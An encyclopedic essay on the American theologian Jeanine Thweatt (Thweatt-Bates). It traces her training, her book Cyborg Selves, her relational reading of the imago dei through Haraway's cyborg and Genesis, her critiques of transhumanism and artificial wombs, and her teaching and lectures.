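# The career and work of the theologian Jeanine Thweatt (Jennifer Thweatt-Bates)

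## Education and early work in theology and science

Jennifer Jeanine Thweatt is an American theologian who writes on science, technology and the idea of the posthuman. She took her doctorate at Princeton Theological Seminary, a Presbyterian school in New Jersey, and her main work is the book *Cyborg Selves* (2012). The publisher's description, reprinted in the Evangelical Philosophical Society's announcement of the book (2012), opens with the question of what the "posthuman" is. Thweatt put that question to her fellow theologians fairly early. They were already arguing over whether Christians should welcome or resist a posthuman future, and she wanted to know which future they meant.

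She has published under several names, so a library catalogue search for only one may miss some of her work. She signed articles in the church journal *Leaven* as Jennifer Thweatt-Bates, and wrote *How to Talk About Religion and Science ... Rationally* (2009) as Jennifer J. Thweatt-Bates and *Cyborg Selves* as Jeanine Thweatt-Bates. A later Flagler College staff profile lists her as Jeanine Thweatt, and the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Academic Advisory Council* lists her as J. Jeanine Thweatt.

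### The terms

Thweatt works mostly in theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is in relation to God and the rest of creation. Much of the field centers on the imago dei, the doctrine, drawn from Genesis, that humans are made in the image of God. Theologians have long disagreed about what that image is, proposing, for example, reason or a relationship with God.

Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology. Thweatt (2009) explains in *Too Much Faith In Progress* that, for transhumanists, becoming posthuman means reaching a state "no longer defined by the tragic necessities of aging and death". A "transhuman" is a human on the way to that state. "Posthuman" can also refer to a view of the human as having no sharp borders with animals and machines. People can be posthuman in this second sense without new technology.

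A cyborg is part organism and part machine. Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science who made the word important to scholars in the humanities, uses the cyborg to represent creatures that fit no pure category. Thweatt's mature view owes much to Haraway. In a later abstract, *Cyborgs in the Garden*, she proposes judging a technology partly by whether it expresses an understanding of ourselves as "relational, hybrid, interdependent".

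### From Harding to Princeton

Thweatt first studied at two universities with ties to the Churches of Christ, a family of American Protestant congregations that grew out of Barton Stone and Alexander Campbell's nineteenth-century movement to restore the church of the New Testament. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2014) is the fullest record of her training. She earned a B.A. in English literature in 1998 at Harding University, where she held a National Merit Scholarship and was named the outstanding English major. After a year in China, she went to Abilene Christian University and completed an M.A. in history and theology in 2002.

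At Abilene, she was a graduate assistant to Douglas Foster, an editor of the standard encyclopedia of the Stone-Campbell movement, and then for two years to the theologian Frederick Aquino. Her master's thesis, whose title and subject she does not give, won the university's Outstanding Thesis Award. In the same year, she presented a paper on chaos and the problem of evil at a *Stone-Campbell Journal* conference. The record does not show whether the paper came out of the thesis.

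Thweatt probably entered Princeton in 2003, though she does not give the date. A Templeton memorial scholarship supported her from 2003 to 2007, after a second year in China. She received her doctorate in 2010. She gives her field as theology and science, while Flagler College lists it as "Philosophy and Theology (Religion and Science)".

Two further awards supported her later years of study, one from the Christian Scholarship Foundation (2007–08) and the Abraham J. Malherbe Graduate Fellowship (2008–09). Marquette University's *Stories of Graduate Student Success* (2023) describes the foundation's fellowship as one for members of the Churches of Christ who are working on doctorates and plan to teach religion or a related subject in higher education. The foundation makes three to five awards a year. If the rules were the same in 2007, Thweatt was still a member of the Churches of Christ while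 she studied at a Presbyterian seminary, and most of her early articles address that church's readers.

As a teaching fellow between 2005 and 2007, she helped with the seminary's courses in systematic theology, a course on theology and film, and another called "Science Fiction, Eschatology and Social Criticism". Eschatology is the doctrine of what Christians expect at the end of history. Teaching it alongside science fiction was good preparation for reading transhumanists, who also write extensively about the end of death.

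### Van Huyssteen's chair and method

In 2004–05 Thweatt was research assistant to J. Wentzel van Huyssteen, a South African theologian at Princeton Theological Seminary. *The Princeton Seminary Catalogue* for that year lists him as James I. McCord Professor of Theology and Science, the only title on its faculty list that mentions science. His chair dealt with how a theologian should reason in the company of scientists.

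Van Huyssteen's answer, which he calls "postfoundational" or "postfoundationalist" rationality, rejects two positions. Foundationalists hold that a belief is rational only if it rests on starting points that are certain for everyone. Theology does badly by that test unless theologians declare scripture to be its own certain starting point. Thoroughgoing postmodernists hold that each community has its own standards of reason, which makes theology safe from refutation but leaves a physicist no reason to listen to it.

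Van Huyssteen argues that both positions fail to give a positive account of human rationality, and that the standard models of how theology relates to science, such as conflict, independence and harmony, are therefore too simple. He treats theology and science as two "reasoning strategies" that draw on shared resources of rationality. In his view, people reason from within a tradition but can still reach judgements that outsiders can assess. In *Postfoundationalism and Interdisciplinarity*, a reply to the philosopher Jerome Stone, he says that dialogue between religion and science works best when it is local and contextual, but he rejects isolating theology from other kinds of knowledge.

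It is unclear how much two traditions share if each reasons from its own context. Van Huyssteen's interest in prehistory is relevant here. In the same reply, he discusses the biological roots of all human rationality, and a common evolutionary origin would at least explain why a theologian and a biologist can follow each other's arguments. Thweatt later used his method and argued with it in her doctoral research.

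### From chaos to the natural order

Her early titles move from general problems about God and nature towards the human being. "Chaos and the Problem of Evil" appeared in the *Stone-Campbell Journal* in 2003. In 2004 she spoke on "Particularity and the Evolution of Morality" at the American Academy of Religion, the main scholarly society in the field. In 2007 she gave a paper at the Christian Scholars Conference on how to talk about theology and science "rationally", and it became her 2009 article in the *Stone-Campbell Journal*. The word "rationally" suggests van Huyssteen's influence, though a title is weak evidence. She also reviewed Mikael Stenmark's *How to Relate Science and Religion* for *Theology Today* in 2006 and wrote the entry on religion and science for a one-volume Bible commentary from Abilene's press.

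This was an unusual subject for a writer from the Churches of Christ. Daniel Brannan reports in *The Two Books Metaphor and Churches of Christ* that members had mostly preferred natural theology, which argues from nature to God, or concordism, which tries to match the Bible's statements to scientific findings. Brannan was reviewing a 2009 book that he calls the first by members to attempt a full integration of evolution into theology. Thweatt had given her paper on evolution and morality five years before the book appeared.

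*On Creation, New Creation and the Natural Order* (2008) shows her own handling of "nature" in a reading of 1 Corinthians 11, where Paul discusses women's head coverings. In the Churches of Christ, supporters of women's leadership cite the passage because the women in it prophesy aloud, while opponents cite its verse that makes man the head of woman. Thweatt works through the passage in order and thinks the real dispute in it is over whether women share in the imago dei.

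Thweatt starts with the headship verse, which ends by calling God the head of Christ. She reasons that "head" cannot mean a superior in a chain of command, since Paul elsewhere nearly identifies Christ with God. Like the biblical scholars Alan Padgett and Jason BeDuhn, she reads verses 4 to 10 as Paul's summary of what some Corinthians believed. On this view, man is the image of God and woman only the reflection of man, because woman was created second. The Corinthian argument omits the line in Genesis 1 where God creates male and female together, and it moves without explanation from "made later" to "made for the sake of". Thweatt reads verses 11 and 12 as Paul's rebuttal, in which he says that every man since has come through a woman and that all things come from God.

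Thweatt's reading depends heavily on attributing verses 4 to 10 to the Corinthians, but Paul does not mark them as a quotation. A reader who takes them as Paul's own words will see verses 11 and 12 as only a qualification. Verse 14 is even harder for Thweatt, because there Paul does appeal to "nature itself". She admits the difficulty, offers her reading as one among many, and says it would be irresponsible to ignore either half of the text. Noting that Paul next appeals to custom, she argues that ideas of nature are always cultural, so an appeal to nature is "a cultural appeal in disguise", and that Christians owe their obedience to the Creator. In *Perfect Righteousness* (2008), a sermon published in *Leaven* that year, she also declines to explain away a difficult text, in which Jesus ignores a Canaanite woman and calls her a dog.

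### Alexander Campbell and the transhumanists

If nature has no moral authority of its own, breaking the natural order is no objection to a technology. Thweatt did not draw that conclusion in 2008, but it prepared for her 2009 article, in which she introduced transhumanism to readers of *Leaven* and criticised the two theologians who had led the Christian reply to it.

She begins with a Barbara Walters television special on life extension from April 2008, then discusses the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded ten years earlier. Some transhumanists, such as Aubrey de Grey, hope to lengthen biological life, while others, such as Ray Kurzweil, expect to move human consciousness into an artificial body or a virtual world. Most are atheists, and they tend to see religion as a way of making people put up with suffering and death.

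In Thweatt's view, Christian critics had unintentionally confirmed that picture. Brent Waters, a Reformed theologian, held that God has given humans a place and ordained its limits, so trying to escape them is sin. (His book appeared in a series co-edited by van Huyssteen, which *Cyborg Selves* would later join.) The Lutheran Ted Peters objected that transhumanists are too optimistic because they trust in progress and forget that evil can grow along with it. Both men start from a dark view of human nature, so transhumanists think the theologians are advocating passivity, the theologians think transhumanists are naive, and neither side addresses the other's concerns.

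Thweatt's church gave her a different starting point. Alexander Campbell was a postmillennialist who expected Christ to return after a golden age that human effort would help bring about. In 1858, with the steam engine and the telegraph in mind, he mocked preachers who thought the end was near. He wrote that "we have too much faith in progress" to believe them. His golden age included peace, good health and abundant crops. Thweatt compares this with a strikingly similar passage in which Bostrom looks forward to longer healthy lives, international cooperation and clean manufacturing.

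Campbell did not think people could manage it alone, because they are fallen and need redemption, but he believed that redemption restores their ability to do good in this life. Thweatt calls this "redeemed human agency" and places it between the pessimism of Waters and Peters and the optimism of the transhumanists. She argues that once a theologian grants that people have a part in building God's future, the question of limits matters less, and the most important questions are what kind of future they are building and "for whose good". She criticizes the transhumanist promise as individualistic, since a life-extending treatment helps only those who receive it, while Campbell's golden age was for everyone.

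This is a new approach to the debate, and the question about who benefits is a good one. Her case for calling transhumanism individualistic is weaker. In the passage she quotes, Bostrom hopes that peace will free military money for the poor, which is hardly an individualistic goal, and the telegraph too helped only the people it reached. Peters could reply that if the power to do good belongs to the redeemed, it guarantees nothing for a movement that, by her own account, consists mostly of atheists. She also does not ask what became of Campbell's optimism when the American Civil War broke out three years later.

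The four-page article uses "posthuman" in the transhumanists' sense throughout and does not discuss Haraway or the cyborg. Thweatt was by then a doctoral candidate, and in October 2009 she lectured at Princeton on "Posthuman Embodiment and the Image of God".

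## The doctoral research and Cyborg Selves

The October lecture was one of several pieces about the body that Thweatt produced as a doctoral candidate. In 2008 she gave a paper at the American Academy of Religion called "The Glorified Body? Transhumanist Dualism and Theological Anthropology". Dualism is the view that mind and body are separate, usually with the mind as the real person. The glorified body is the transformed body that Christians expect to have at the resurrection. The title suggests that the paper compares the Christian hope for a better body with the hope of transhumanists such as Kurzweil to move the mind out of the body.

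Thweatt's curriculum vitae lists more work of this kind from 2009. In March she spoke at Princeton on divine and human embodiment in Mechthild, presumably the medieval mystic Mechthild of Magdeburg. That year she and Anna Mercedes published "Bound in the Spiral Dance", a chapter on spirituality and technology. Its title comes from the last sentence of Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto*, where Haraway writes that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess. On 1 December Thweatt gave a lecture at Princeton, "Theological Anthropology and the Posthuman".

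The dissertation for her 2010 doctorate is hard to trace because her CV omits its title, supervisor and committee, and there seems to be no public library record of it. Ashgate published *Cyborg Selves* two years later with the subtitle "A Theological Anthropology of the Posthuman", which is nearly the title of the December lecture. Judging by the dates and the subject, the book is probably a revised dissertation. Van Huyssteen seems the most likely supervisor, but this is a guess.

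Thweatt published three book chapters in 2011, between the doctorate and *Cyborg Selves*. "Posthuman Selves", on bodies, cognitive processes and technologies, appeared in a collection on personhood that van Huyssteen co-edited. "Feminism, Religion and Science" appeared in a Routledge companion to religion and science. The third, "Artificial Wombs and Cyborg Births", is about transhumanist hopes of leaving gender behind.

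### Two manifestos

According to its abstract, *Cyborg Selves* argues that theologians must pay attention to which form of the posthuman they are discussing, and that a posthuman theology is possible, even desirable, provided that its posthuman matches "a theological vision of the human". The first claim is modest and hard to dispute, but the second needs a long argument, which Thweatt makes in six chapters: one each on Haraway, the transhumanists, a comparison of the two, Christian accounts of the human, her own account, and Christ.

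Hashmi, an American attorney, gives the fullest summary of these chapters in *Religion and the Posthuman Discourse* (2020), a review for Muslim readers published by Traversing Tradition.

Thweatt begins with Haraway's cyborg. *Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, an article in the journal *Zygon*, recounts that the space scientist Manfred Clynes coined the word. Films like *Terminator* (1984) made the cyborg an emotionless killer, but Haraway's 1985 essay turned it into a figure of liberation. In Thweatt's reading, Haraway traces the breakdown of the old categories to ordinary biology rather than new machines, specifically to decades of research into evolution, which left no firm line between humans and other animals. If so, people were hybrids long before anyone had an implant. Haraway's feminist conclusion is that if "nature" is itself a category people have constructed, no one can appeal to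 a fixed female nature to tell women what they are.

Haraway calls herself anti-Catholic but keeps using Christian images. For example, she presents OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse engineered to carry a cancer gene, as a suffering saviour. Thweatt takes these images seriously and finds in Haraway a "sacramental materialism", a view of matter as something that can carry the sacred, as bread and wine do in the Christian sacrament. She thinks Haraway's refusal to separate material things from their meanings is the philosophical result of a sacramental outlook. Thweatt may well be right about where Haraway's habits of thought came from, but this is weaker evidence that Haraway's cyborg has room for God, because matter can be meaningful without conveying God's grace.

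Thweatt uses another manifesto, Simon Young's *Designer Evolution* (2006), to represent the transhumanists, and also cites other leading figures. Young's posthuman is a being that has clearly surpassed humans by present standards. He answers the charge of eugenics by saying that enhancement would be voluntary, and he sees it as extending the reason and self-determination that people already have. He also expects belief in God and an afterlife to fade once technology overcomes death. Among other transhumanists, those who call themselves democratic, such as the sociologist James Hughes, care about liberty and equality, while hedonistic transhumanists aim to abolish suffering.

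Young's hostility to religion makes him a convenient opponent for a theologian. Hughes would have been harder to oppose, since he argues that some part of transhumanism is compatible with some part of almost every faith. According to Hashmi, Thweatt agrees with Hughes on this but asks whether the compatible parts are the ones that will shape the posthuman.

The third chapter compares the two visions. Haraway and the transhumanists both think that humans can change and that the posthuman is achievable, and both reject the soul. Neither treats nature as sacred, so the complaint that someone is "tampering with nature" has no force against either. (Thweatt had already argued in 2008 that Christians owe nature no obedience.) They disagree about the purpose of the change. Haraway wants to remake bodies, in company with animals and machines, and she distrusts every division of the world into two.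 Many transhumanists want to preserve an individual's rational mind by improving the body or, with uploading, abandoning it.

This is presumably the dualism of the 2008 paper. A transhumanist who denies the soul can answer the charge of dualism by saying that the mind is a pattern that always needs some body to run on. Thweatt can still object that such a person treats any particular body as replaceable. That objection works best against uploading, and does not apply to de Grey's hope of a longer biological life.

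Critics often call transhumanism a pseudo-religion in which technology takes the place of salvation. Thweatt finds this unhelpful because it stops people discussing the substance of transhumanism. Yet she treats the religious echoes in Haraway as an opening for theology. If such echoes count in Haraway's favor, they should count at least somewhat in Young's. The most likely defense is that the content differs, since Haraway's images draw attention to flesh and suffering, while Young promises an escape from both.

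### The image of God

So far Thweatt has shown that there are at least two conceptions of the posthuman, which is enough to establish the first part of her thesis. To prefer one of them on Christian grounds, she needs a Christian account of the human. The fourth chapter considers how many such accounts there are.

"Substantive" interpretations of the imago dei (image of God) locate the image in something humans have, usually reason. Augustine considered soul and body separate substances and identified the self with the soul. Aquinas tied the two more closely, making the soul the form of the body, but he too located the image in reason. "Functional" interpretations locate the image in a task. The German biblical scholar Gerhard von Rad held that Genesis gives the purpose of the image, human rule over the world, but not its content. Theologians who see humans as God's agents or co-creators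 can welcome new technology as a way to share in God's continuing work. Others see it as hubris because it treats the body as raw material for the human will.

Thweatt argues that this ambiguity leaves theologians room to think about the posthuman, but it also makes the second part of her thesis harder to establish. She objects that substantive interpretations "privilege disembodied notions of intellect, rationality, mind, or soul", which is close to her objection to the transhumanists. But a Christian who thinks the image of God is reason has some cause to prefer the transhumanists to Haraway, since an uploaded mind would still reason. Support for the cyborg therefore comes from a relational account of the image rather than from the tradition as a whole, and much of the book's case depends on whether Thweatt can give independent grounds for holding such an account.

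Thweatt builds her own account in the fifth chapter, "Constructing a Theological Post-Anthropology", which Hashmi discusses only briefly. A post on Thweatt's blog from the months before she finished her doctorate illustrates how she argued.

### Adam and Eve as cyborgs

Thweatt's *the cyborgs in the Garden* (2009) appeared on 2 November, between the two Princeton lectures. It begins and ends with an ellipsis and has footnotes, so it looks like an extract from something longer, perhaps the dissertation. In it she sets out to contradict Haraway, using Haraway's own method of arguing through provocative figures.

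Haraway had contrasted the cyborg with Frankenstein's monster, who hopes that his maker will save him by making him a mate, and so restore the garden. The cyborg does not hope to be saved in this way, and does not want a community modelled on the family. It "would not recognize the Garden of Eden", Haraway writes, because "it is not made of mud and cannot dream of returning to dust". She is rejecting stories in which everything was once whole and natural, then broke, and will one day be whole again.

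Thweatt replies that Genesis does not have to be that kind of story. Adam has no mother. God manufactures him out of material, much as a rabbi makes a golem, which Metanexus' *The Cyborg and the Golem* describes as a man of clay in Jewish legend, brought to life by prayer and incantation. God then makes Eve from a piece of Adam, which Thweatt sees as a strange anticipation of modern biotechnology. On this reading, the first humans were artefacts, without the organic, natural origin that readers usually find in the story.

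Her second argument concerns relationships. She says that only God's choice to relate to the human sets it apart, not anything in the creature itself. The human then lives and talks with God, the animals and another human. So to be a cyborg in God's image is to be "simultaneously kin and other" to God, to other people and to nonhuman creatures. The borders between these remain, but she calls them "conditions of relationship". A person can only relate to something that is close enough to meet but distinct from that person.

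The first argument is clever but meets only part of Haraway's objection. In Genesis, God forms the man from the dust of the ground, so Adam is made of mud and will return to it, unlike Haraway's cyborg. Eve is a harder case, because God makes a female companion for a lonely male creature, which is what Frankenstein's monster asks for. Thweatt says that the story need not be read in a "heteronormative" way, and she describes Eve simply as another human. That reading is possible, but it does not follow just from the fact that Adam and Eve were manufactured.

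In *Eve as Cyborg*, the biblical scholar Colleen Conway (2021) also identifies Eve as a cyborg, but for different reasons and with less hope. She argues that Eve is an ancient forerunner of the female cyborg because, like the man-made women of later stories, Eve was made to satisfy male desire and then followed her own. Conway thinks such figures express men's desires and fears, and that Haraway's cyborg has not yet brought the promised freedom from gender. If Conway is right, Thweatt is right that Eve is a cyborg, but recognizing this does little by itself to liberate Eve.

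The argument from relationships is stronger, because it would hold even if God had made Adam in some other way. It is also compatible with Haraway's description of cyborgs as wary of holism but "needy for connection". But a dog is also both kin and other to God, to humans and to other dogs. Thweatt has to answer that God chose to relate to humans in a particular way, but then God's choice makes the image, and hybridity is only the condition in which humans receive it. She may accept that, in which case the cyborg would describe what humans share with other creatures, and the doctrine of the imago dei would still be needed to supply whatever is special about humans.

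Thweatt then turns to the Fall, when Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit. She rejects the usual Christian teaching that humans lost their innocence there, and the view of many Christians that the Fall also damaged the image of God in them. In her view, there was no original innocence to lose, and the image continues because it is a relationship. She argues that the Fall changed the border between the human and the divine, which Adam and Eve tried to renegotiate.

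Here she argues against van Huyssteen, who discusses Genesis 3:22 in his Gifford Lectures on human uniqueness, *Alone in the World?* (2006). In that verse, God observes that the humans have become like God in knowing good and evil. Van Huyssteen regards this new likeness as negative and in tension with the closeness God had intended. He thinks it breaks down "necessary boundaries" between the two worlds, and that nothing in the narrative reconciles it with the likeness God gave at creation.

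Thweatt answers van Huyssteen from his own work. He puts rationality at the center of being human, and the fruit gives knowledge. She asks how acquiring this capacity can be wholly bad if people come to know one another and God through it. She adds that eating is a material act, so Adam and Eve were taking something of the divine into their bodies, which is the sort of thing cyborgs do. She stops short of calling the Fall a "happy fault", the old Christian phrase for a sin that turned out to be fortunate, and says the cyborg is capable of both good and evil.

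This exposes a strain in van Huyssteen's position, but he can reply that one can value knowledge and still regret how someone got it, as one can value money and condemn a theft. In Genesis the wrong lies in breaking a command, which Thweatt's post does not mention. The post also does not discuss what happens next, when the pair hide from God and Adam blames Eve. An account that defines humans by their relationships ought to treat the damage to those relationships as the most important part of the story. Her reading works better against Waters, who held that trying to escape the limits God has set is sin. If even the first crossing of a border was not wholly blameworthy, a theologian cannot condemn a technology merely for crossing one.

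She kept the image for years, and Thweatt gave a 2018 lecture in Oxford under almost the same title.

### Christ as the "ultimate human"

The last chapter of the book discusses Christology, the natural place for a theologian to look for hybridity, since Christians already believe in one person who is both human and divine. In a reply to a reader, Hashmi quotes a passage in which Thweatt describes this as "distributed cognition", the theory that thinking is spread across brains, bodies and surroundings. In this view, God dwells specially in a human being, and other people may join with the divine in a similar "posthuman hybridity" in daily life. Near the end, Thweatt proposes that Christians consider Christ as the "ultimate human", who fulfils their longing for goodness as God's creatures.

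Indwelling lets Thweatt extend hybridity to God without supposing that God is one more part of the machine. Traditional theologians will think it too weak, because the Council of Chalcedon taught in 451 that Christ is a single person, fully divine and fully human. A man in whom God specially dwells could be merely a very holy man. Thweatt would need to explain how God's indwelling in Christ differs in kind from God's indwelling in others, or accept that it differs only in degree.

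"Ultimate human" is also an odd phrase for an ally of Haraway, who mistrusts any single ideal that everyone is supposed to grow into. It sounds more like Young, although his ideal is reason and power while Thweatt's is goodness, and this difference matters more than the similar wording. But the cyborg cannot supply an ideal of goodness because, by Thweatt's own account, it is capable of both good and evil. Her standard for judging posthuman futures therefore has to come from Christ. The book makes a good case that Haraway's posthuman is compatible with one kind of Christian theology, but it gives less reason to think that such a theology needs Haraway.

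### Artificial wombs

Thweatt's 2011 chapter applies the same approach to artificial wombs. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined pregnancy outside the body, which he called ectogenesis. In 1970 the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone called for the technology to free women from the burden of reproduction, and some transhumanists have taken up her idea. The chapter's subtitle refers to "postgenderism", the hope that technology will let people leave gender behind.

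*Artificial Wombs and the Posthuman World* (2022), from the book *Humans 2.0*, quotes two passages of her chapter. In the first, she writes that gender inequality is located "not in human relationships but in the human body", so the remedy must be partly biological. She is almost certainly describing the postgenderists' premise, since her own emphasis is on relationships. In the second, she writes that artificial wombs, by removing pregnancy and childbirth, would allow women's bodies "to function more like men's bodies". She comments drily, "an androgynous postgender future indeed", since the supposedly neutral body of that future would be a man's.

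In Thweatt's reading, Adam and Eve are cyborgs made in God's image, and neither came from a womb, so she could not have objected that artificial wombs are unnatural. She could still ask whose body a technology takes as the standard and how it affects people's relationships. In the passages in *Humans 2.0*, she asks the first question.

It is a good criticism of Firestone's hope, because if employers and husbands penalise women for being pregnant, a machine that replaces pregnancy does not change those men and employers. The philosopher Anna Smajdor has a narrower argument that is harder to answer this way. She points out that women, unlike men, cannot have a child without risking their health, privacy or bodily integrity. A woman might want to avoid those risks without wanting a male body.

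Actual research on artificial wombs has aimed to save premature babies. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia put eight fetal lambs, at a stage equivalent to 22 to 24 weeks of human pregnancy, into sealed bags of fluid. After four weeks they were as healthy as lambs that had stayed in the womb. Santa Clara University's *A philosophy professor examines the ethics behind artificial womb technology* describes a complete artificial pregnancy as still speculative. Thweatt's criticism hardly applies to the medical use, because a premature baby has already left the womb and the alternative is an incubator. Rodger and Blackshaw (2024), in *Detached From Humanity*, treat such neonatal care as a separate use of the technology. They also found that Christians had engaged very little with artificial wombs, thirteen years after Thweatt's chapter appeared.

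## Teaching posts, later writing and views on AI

In 2011, Thweatt became assistant professor of theology at New Brunswick Theological Seminary, a Reformed school in New Jersey. It is the only professorship on her CV. She had already taught on and off for more than ten years. She taught at Hubei Teacher's College in China in 1998–99, then returned to Harding in 1999 as an adjunct, a part-time instructor hired by the course. She spent 2002–03 at Hunan University of International Economics and was an adjunct at Abilene Christian in 2004 and 2005, while studying at Princeton.

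New Brunswick first hired her as an adjunct in 2010. She taught a two-part course there, Foundations of Theology, and in June 2012 she organised a conference panel on the seminary's anti-racism initiative. Her CV dates the assistant professorship to 2011–12. The publisher's page for *Cyborg Selves* still lists it as her current post, in the same words that the Evangelical Philosophical Society used in November 2012, so the publisher has evidently never updated the biography.

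She was then an adjunct at The College of New Jersey (2013–14) and at Princeton Theological Seminary (2014). She may have stayed longer at the college, because Samford University's *Theological Reflections on Technology and Human Enhancement*, a page about a September 2015 conference, lists her under it. Her CV dates from January 2014, too early to show whether she did.

By 2016–17 she was at Flagler College in St. Augustine, Florida, where she won the Dean's Award for Excellence in Teaching. In 2018 she was a visiting lecturer of humanities. The college now lists her on its staff as an adviser for its core curriculum, but gives no date for the change. Parts of its profile of her are old. The latest talk listed is from November 2017, and a chapter published in 2018 is still listed as forthcoming.

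### Courses for pastors and scientists

From 2010 to 2012 Thweatt also taught at the Science for Ministry Institute, a Princeton Theological Seminary program that van Huyssteen co-directed. He told Science and Religion Today, in *Can This Program Foster Productive Dialogue?* (2009), that ministers and religious scientists often struggled to discuss theology and science constructively in their own ministries.

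The institute's remedy was to teach pastors and scientists in pairs, with a pastor or other church leader applying together with a scientist from the same congregation or ministry. Each pair took a core course on origins and human nature, then chose electives over three years, in sessions of one, three or five days. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds a good deal of work on science and religion, paid most of the cost. The arrangement fits van Huyssteen's view that dialogue between theology and science works best when it is local, though neither he nor Thweatt seems to have made the connection in print. Its reach was limited, because a program for "scientifically-curious" pastors and "theologically-sensitive" scientists attracts people who are already willing to talk, and the congregations where the quarrel is worst are unlikely to send a pair.

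Thweatt announced her two courses in a blog post, *Science for Ministry Institute* (2009). She and Kenneth Reynhout taught the five-day core course, "Questions in Theology and Science", which introduced questions about origins and human nature. The institute's wider curriculum ranged from cosmology and human evolution to neuroscience and morality. Her three-day elective was "The Human Person in a Technological Age", and she joked that the title really meant she had been invited to teach her dissertation. If so, the pastors and scientists probably heard about Haraway, the transhumanists and the imago dei two years before *Cyborg Selves* came out. She later also taught the elective online.

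At Princeton Seminary she gave two lectures on Darwin and theology in September 2012 and taught a course called "Human Origins & Ends: Evolution, Technology & Theological Anthropology". The course covered both where humans came from and what technology may turn them into, which are usually taught separately. Combining them fits her view, shared with Haraway, that evolution had already made people hybrids before any engineer altered them.

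Her Flagler courses were more general: a first-year seminar, a "keystone" seminar, an introduction to philosophy and a survey of world religions. None has technology in its title, though any of them may have covered cyborgs. In those years she presented her research on the posthuman mainly in lectures and book chapters.

### Lectures, 2013 to 2017

After her doctorate, Thweatt regularly presented conference papers, including "Prosthetic Beauty" (2010) and "Cyborgs, Dogs and Jesus" (2011), which discusses Haraway's worldly and religious figures. After her book came out, colleges began inviting her to speak to wider audiences. In September 2013 she gave the Beck Lecture, part of a series on science and religion at Southwestern College in Kansas, under the title "Monkeys, Cyborgs, and the Imago Dei".

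Southwestern College's *Dr. Jeanine Thweatt-Bates to give Beck Lecture on Cyborg Spirituality* advertised the lecture differently, as a talk on what artificial intelligence means for the traditional understanding of human spirituality. The talk was to address whether cyborgs can be spiritual and whether they can have "genuine belief". The question about cyborgs is easy for Thweatt to answer, because she thinks humans are cyborgs and many humans believe in God. It is harder to answer for a machine with no organic part, which is not a cyborg in the ordinary sense of the word. Her account of hybridity does not obviously extend to such a machine. The notice does not give her answers, and she does not list a published version of the lecture.

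Two years later she was a keynote speaker at a conference on transhumanism and the church at Samford University in Alabama. The other speakers included Ron Cole-Turner, who had edited the book containing her chapter on artificial wombs, and Joel Garreau, the author of *Radical Evolution*. The philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke gave one of the shorter papers, "Christian Cyborgs", in which he made a "plea for a moderate transhumanism".

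In April 2017 Thweatt spoke in Münster at a German conference on transhumanism in theology, philosophy and natural science. She took part in a symposium on posthumanism and transhumanism at the University of Toronto that July, and in November she presented "Biological Frameworks and Cyborg Theologies" for the International Society for Science and Religion.

### A cyborg Christ in German

The Münster conference shares its title with Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's book *Designobjekt Mensch* (roughly, "the human being as an object of design"). The book's contributors examine transhumanism from the perspectives of the history of ideas, philosophy, theology, natural science and social science. Thweatt wrote the last of the five theology chapters. Cole-Turner wrote another, and Johannes Grössl wrote one on whether transhumanism would improve human nature or destroy it.

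Thweatt published the sixteen-page *Cyborg-Christus* in 2018. The title translates as "Cyborg Christ: Transhumanism and the Holiness of the Body", though Flagler's profile gives the last words as "the Sacred Body". She seems to return to the last chapter of *Cyborg Selves*, where she described Christ as a human being in whom God specially dwells. In the new title she goes further and calls Christ a cyborg.

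The second half of the title raises a problem for her. Many Christians who call the body holy mean that people should leave it as God made it, and they could cite its holiness against implants and genetic enhancement. Thweatt cannot mean that, since she thinks there was never an unmixed natural body to preserve. If she is consistent, she must think a body is holy because of its relationship to God, so an artificial hip does not make it less holy. This view would allow her to accept many changes to the body and still give her a reason to resist uploading, which treats the body as disposable. This is a reconstruction from her earlier work and the chapter's title.

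### "Cyborgs in the Garden"

The abstract of Thweatt's 2018 lecture at the Ian Ramsey Centre for Science and Religion in Oxford is the fullest short statement of her later view. In it she looks for a way of judging technologies, a more practical aim than that of her 2009 blog post on Adam and Eve.

Thweatt begins with the usual question about technologies that could transform people, "what sort of creature do we want to become". She says it presupposes an answer to an earlier one, what sort of creature we are now. To answer that, she places the cyborg in Eden, by which she means that to be human is to be made in God's image and to be a cyborg at the same time. She directs this claim at four views:

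- **"Anti-material supernaturalism"**, presumably the belief that only the spiritual side of a person matters and the body is a burden.
- **"Anti-spiritual materialism"**, the reverse, on which people are matter and talk of spirit is empty.
- **"Anti-technological naturalism"**, which treats the natural human as the real one and technology as an intrusion.
- **"Anti-social anthropology"**, an account of the human that starts from the self-sufficient individual.

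Thweatt names these views but does not define them in the abstract, so the explanations here are interpretations. The first two look like opposites, yet some transhumanists seem to hold a version of both. A person who hopes to upload his mind may deny that he has a soul and still want to leave his body behind. The cyborg is a good answer to the third view, at least for anyone who accepts that people have always depended on tools. Thweatt's answer to the second is weaker, because it appeals to the doctrine that people are made in God's image, which a materialist has no reason to accept.

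In her positive argument, she reads the doctrine of the imago dei in terms of relationships and concludes that relationality, with humans and nonhumans alike, defines people theologically. She also draws on Haraway to conclude that relationality follows from being a hybrid. She intends these conclusions to show what is valuable about humanity, and so to give a starting point for judging a technology.

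The second part is weaker. A hybrid depends on its parts, but so does reinforced concrete, and nobody would say that concrete has relationships. Thweatt needs a richer kind of hybridity, in which the parts respond to one another. Living bodies have it, as anyone who has adjusted to a prosthetic leg knows. But then the relationships come much more from this responsiveness than from being a mixture.

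Her later view is also in tension with her earlier writing. In 2008 she denied that Christians owe nature any obedience, but ten years later she judged technologies by the kind of creature humans are, which sounds like an appeal to human nature. Her best defence is probably that the relationship with God is a gift and a calling as well as a fact, so a Christian could have a duty to live by it without having a duty to follow nature in general. This defence works for readers who share her theology. Others would need a separate reason to value relationships, though most already have one.

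She ends with two questions to ask of any proposed technology. The first is whether it expresses an understanding of people as relational, hybrid, interdependent and responsive to one another and their surroundings. The second is whether it increases "our capacity for responsiveness and agency" in the material world people share with one another and with nonhumans.

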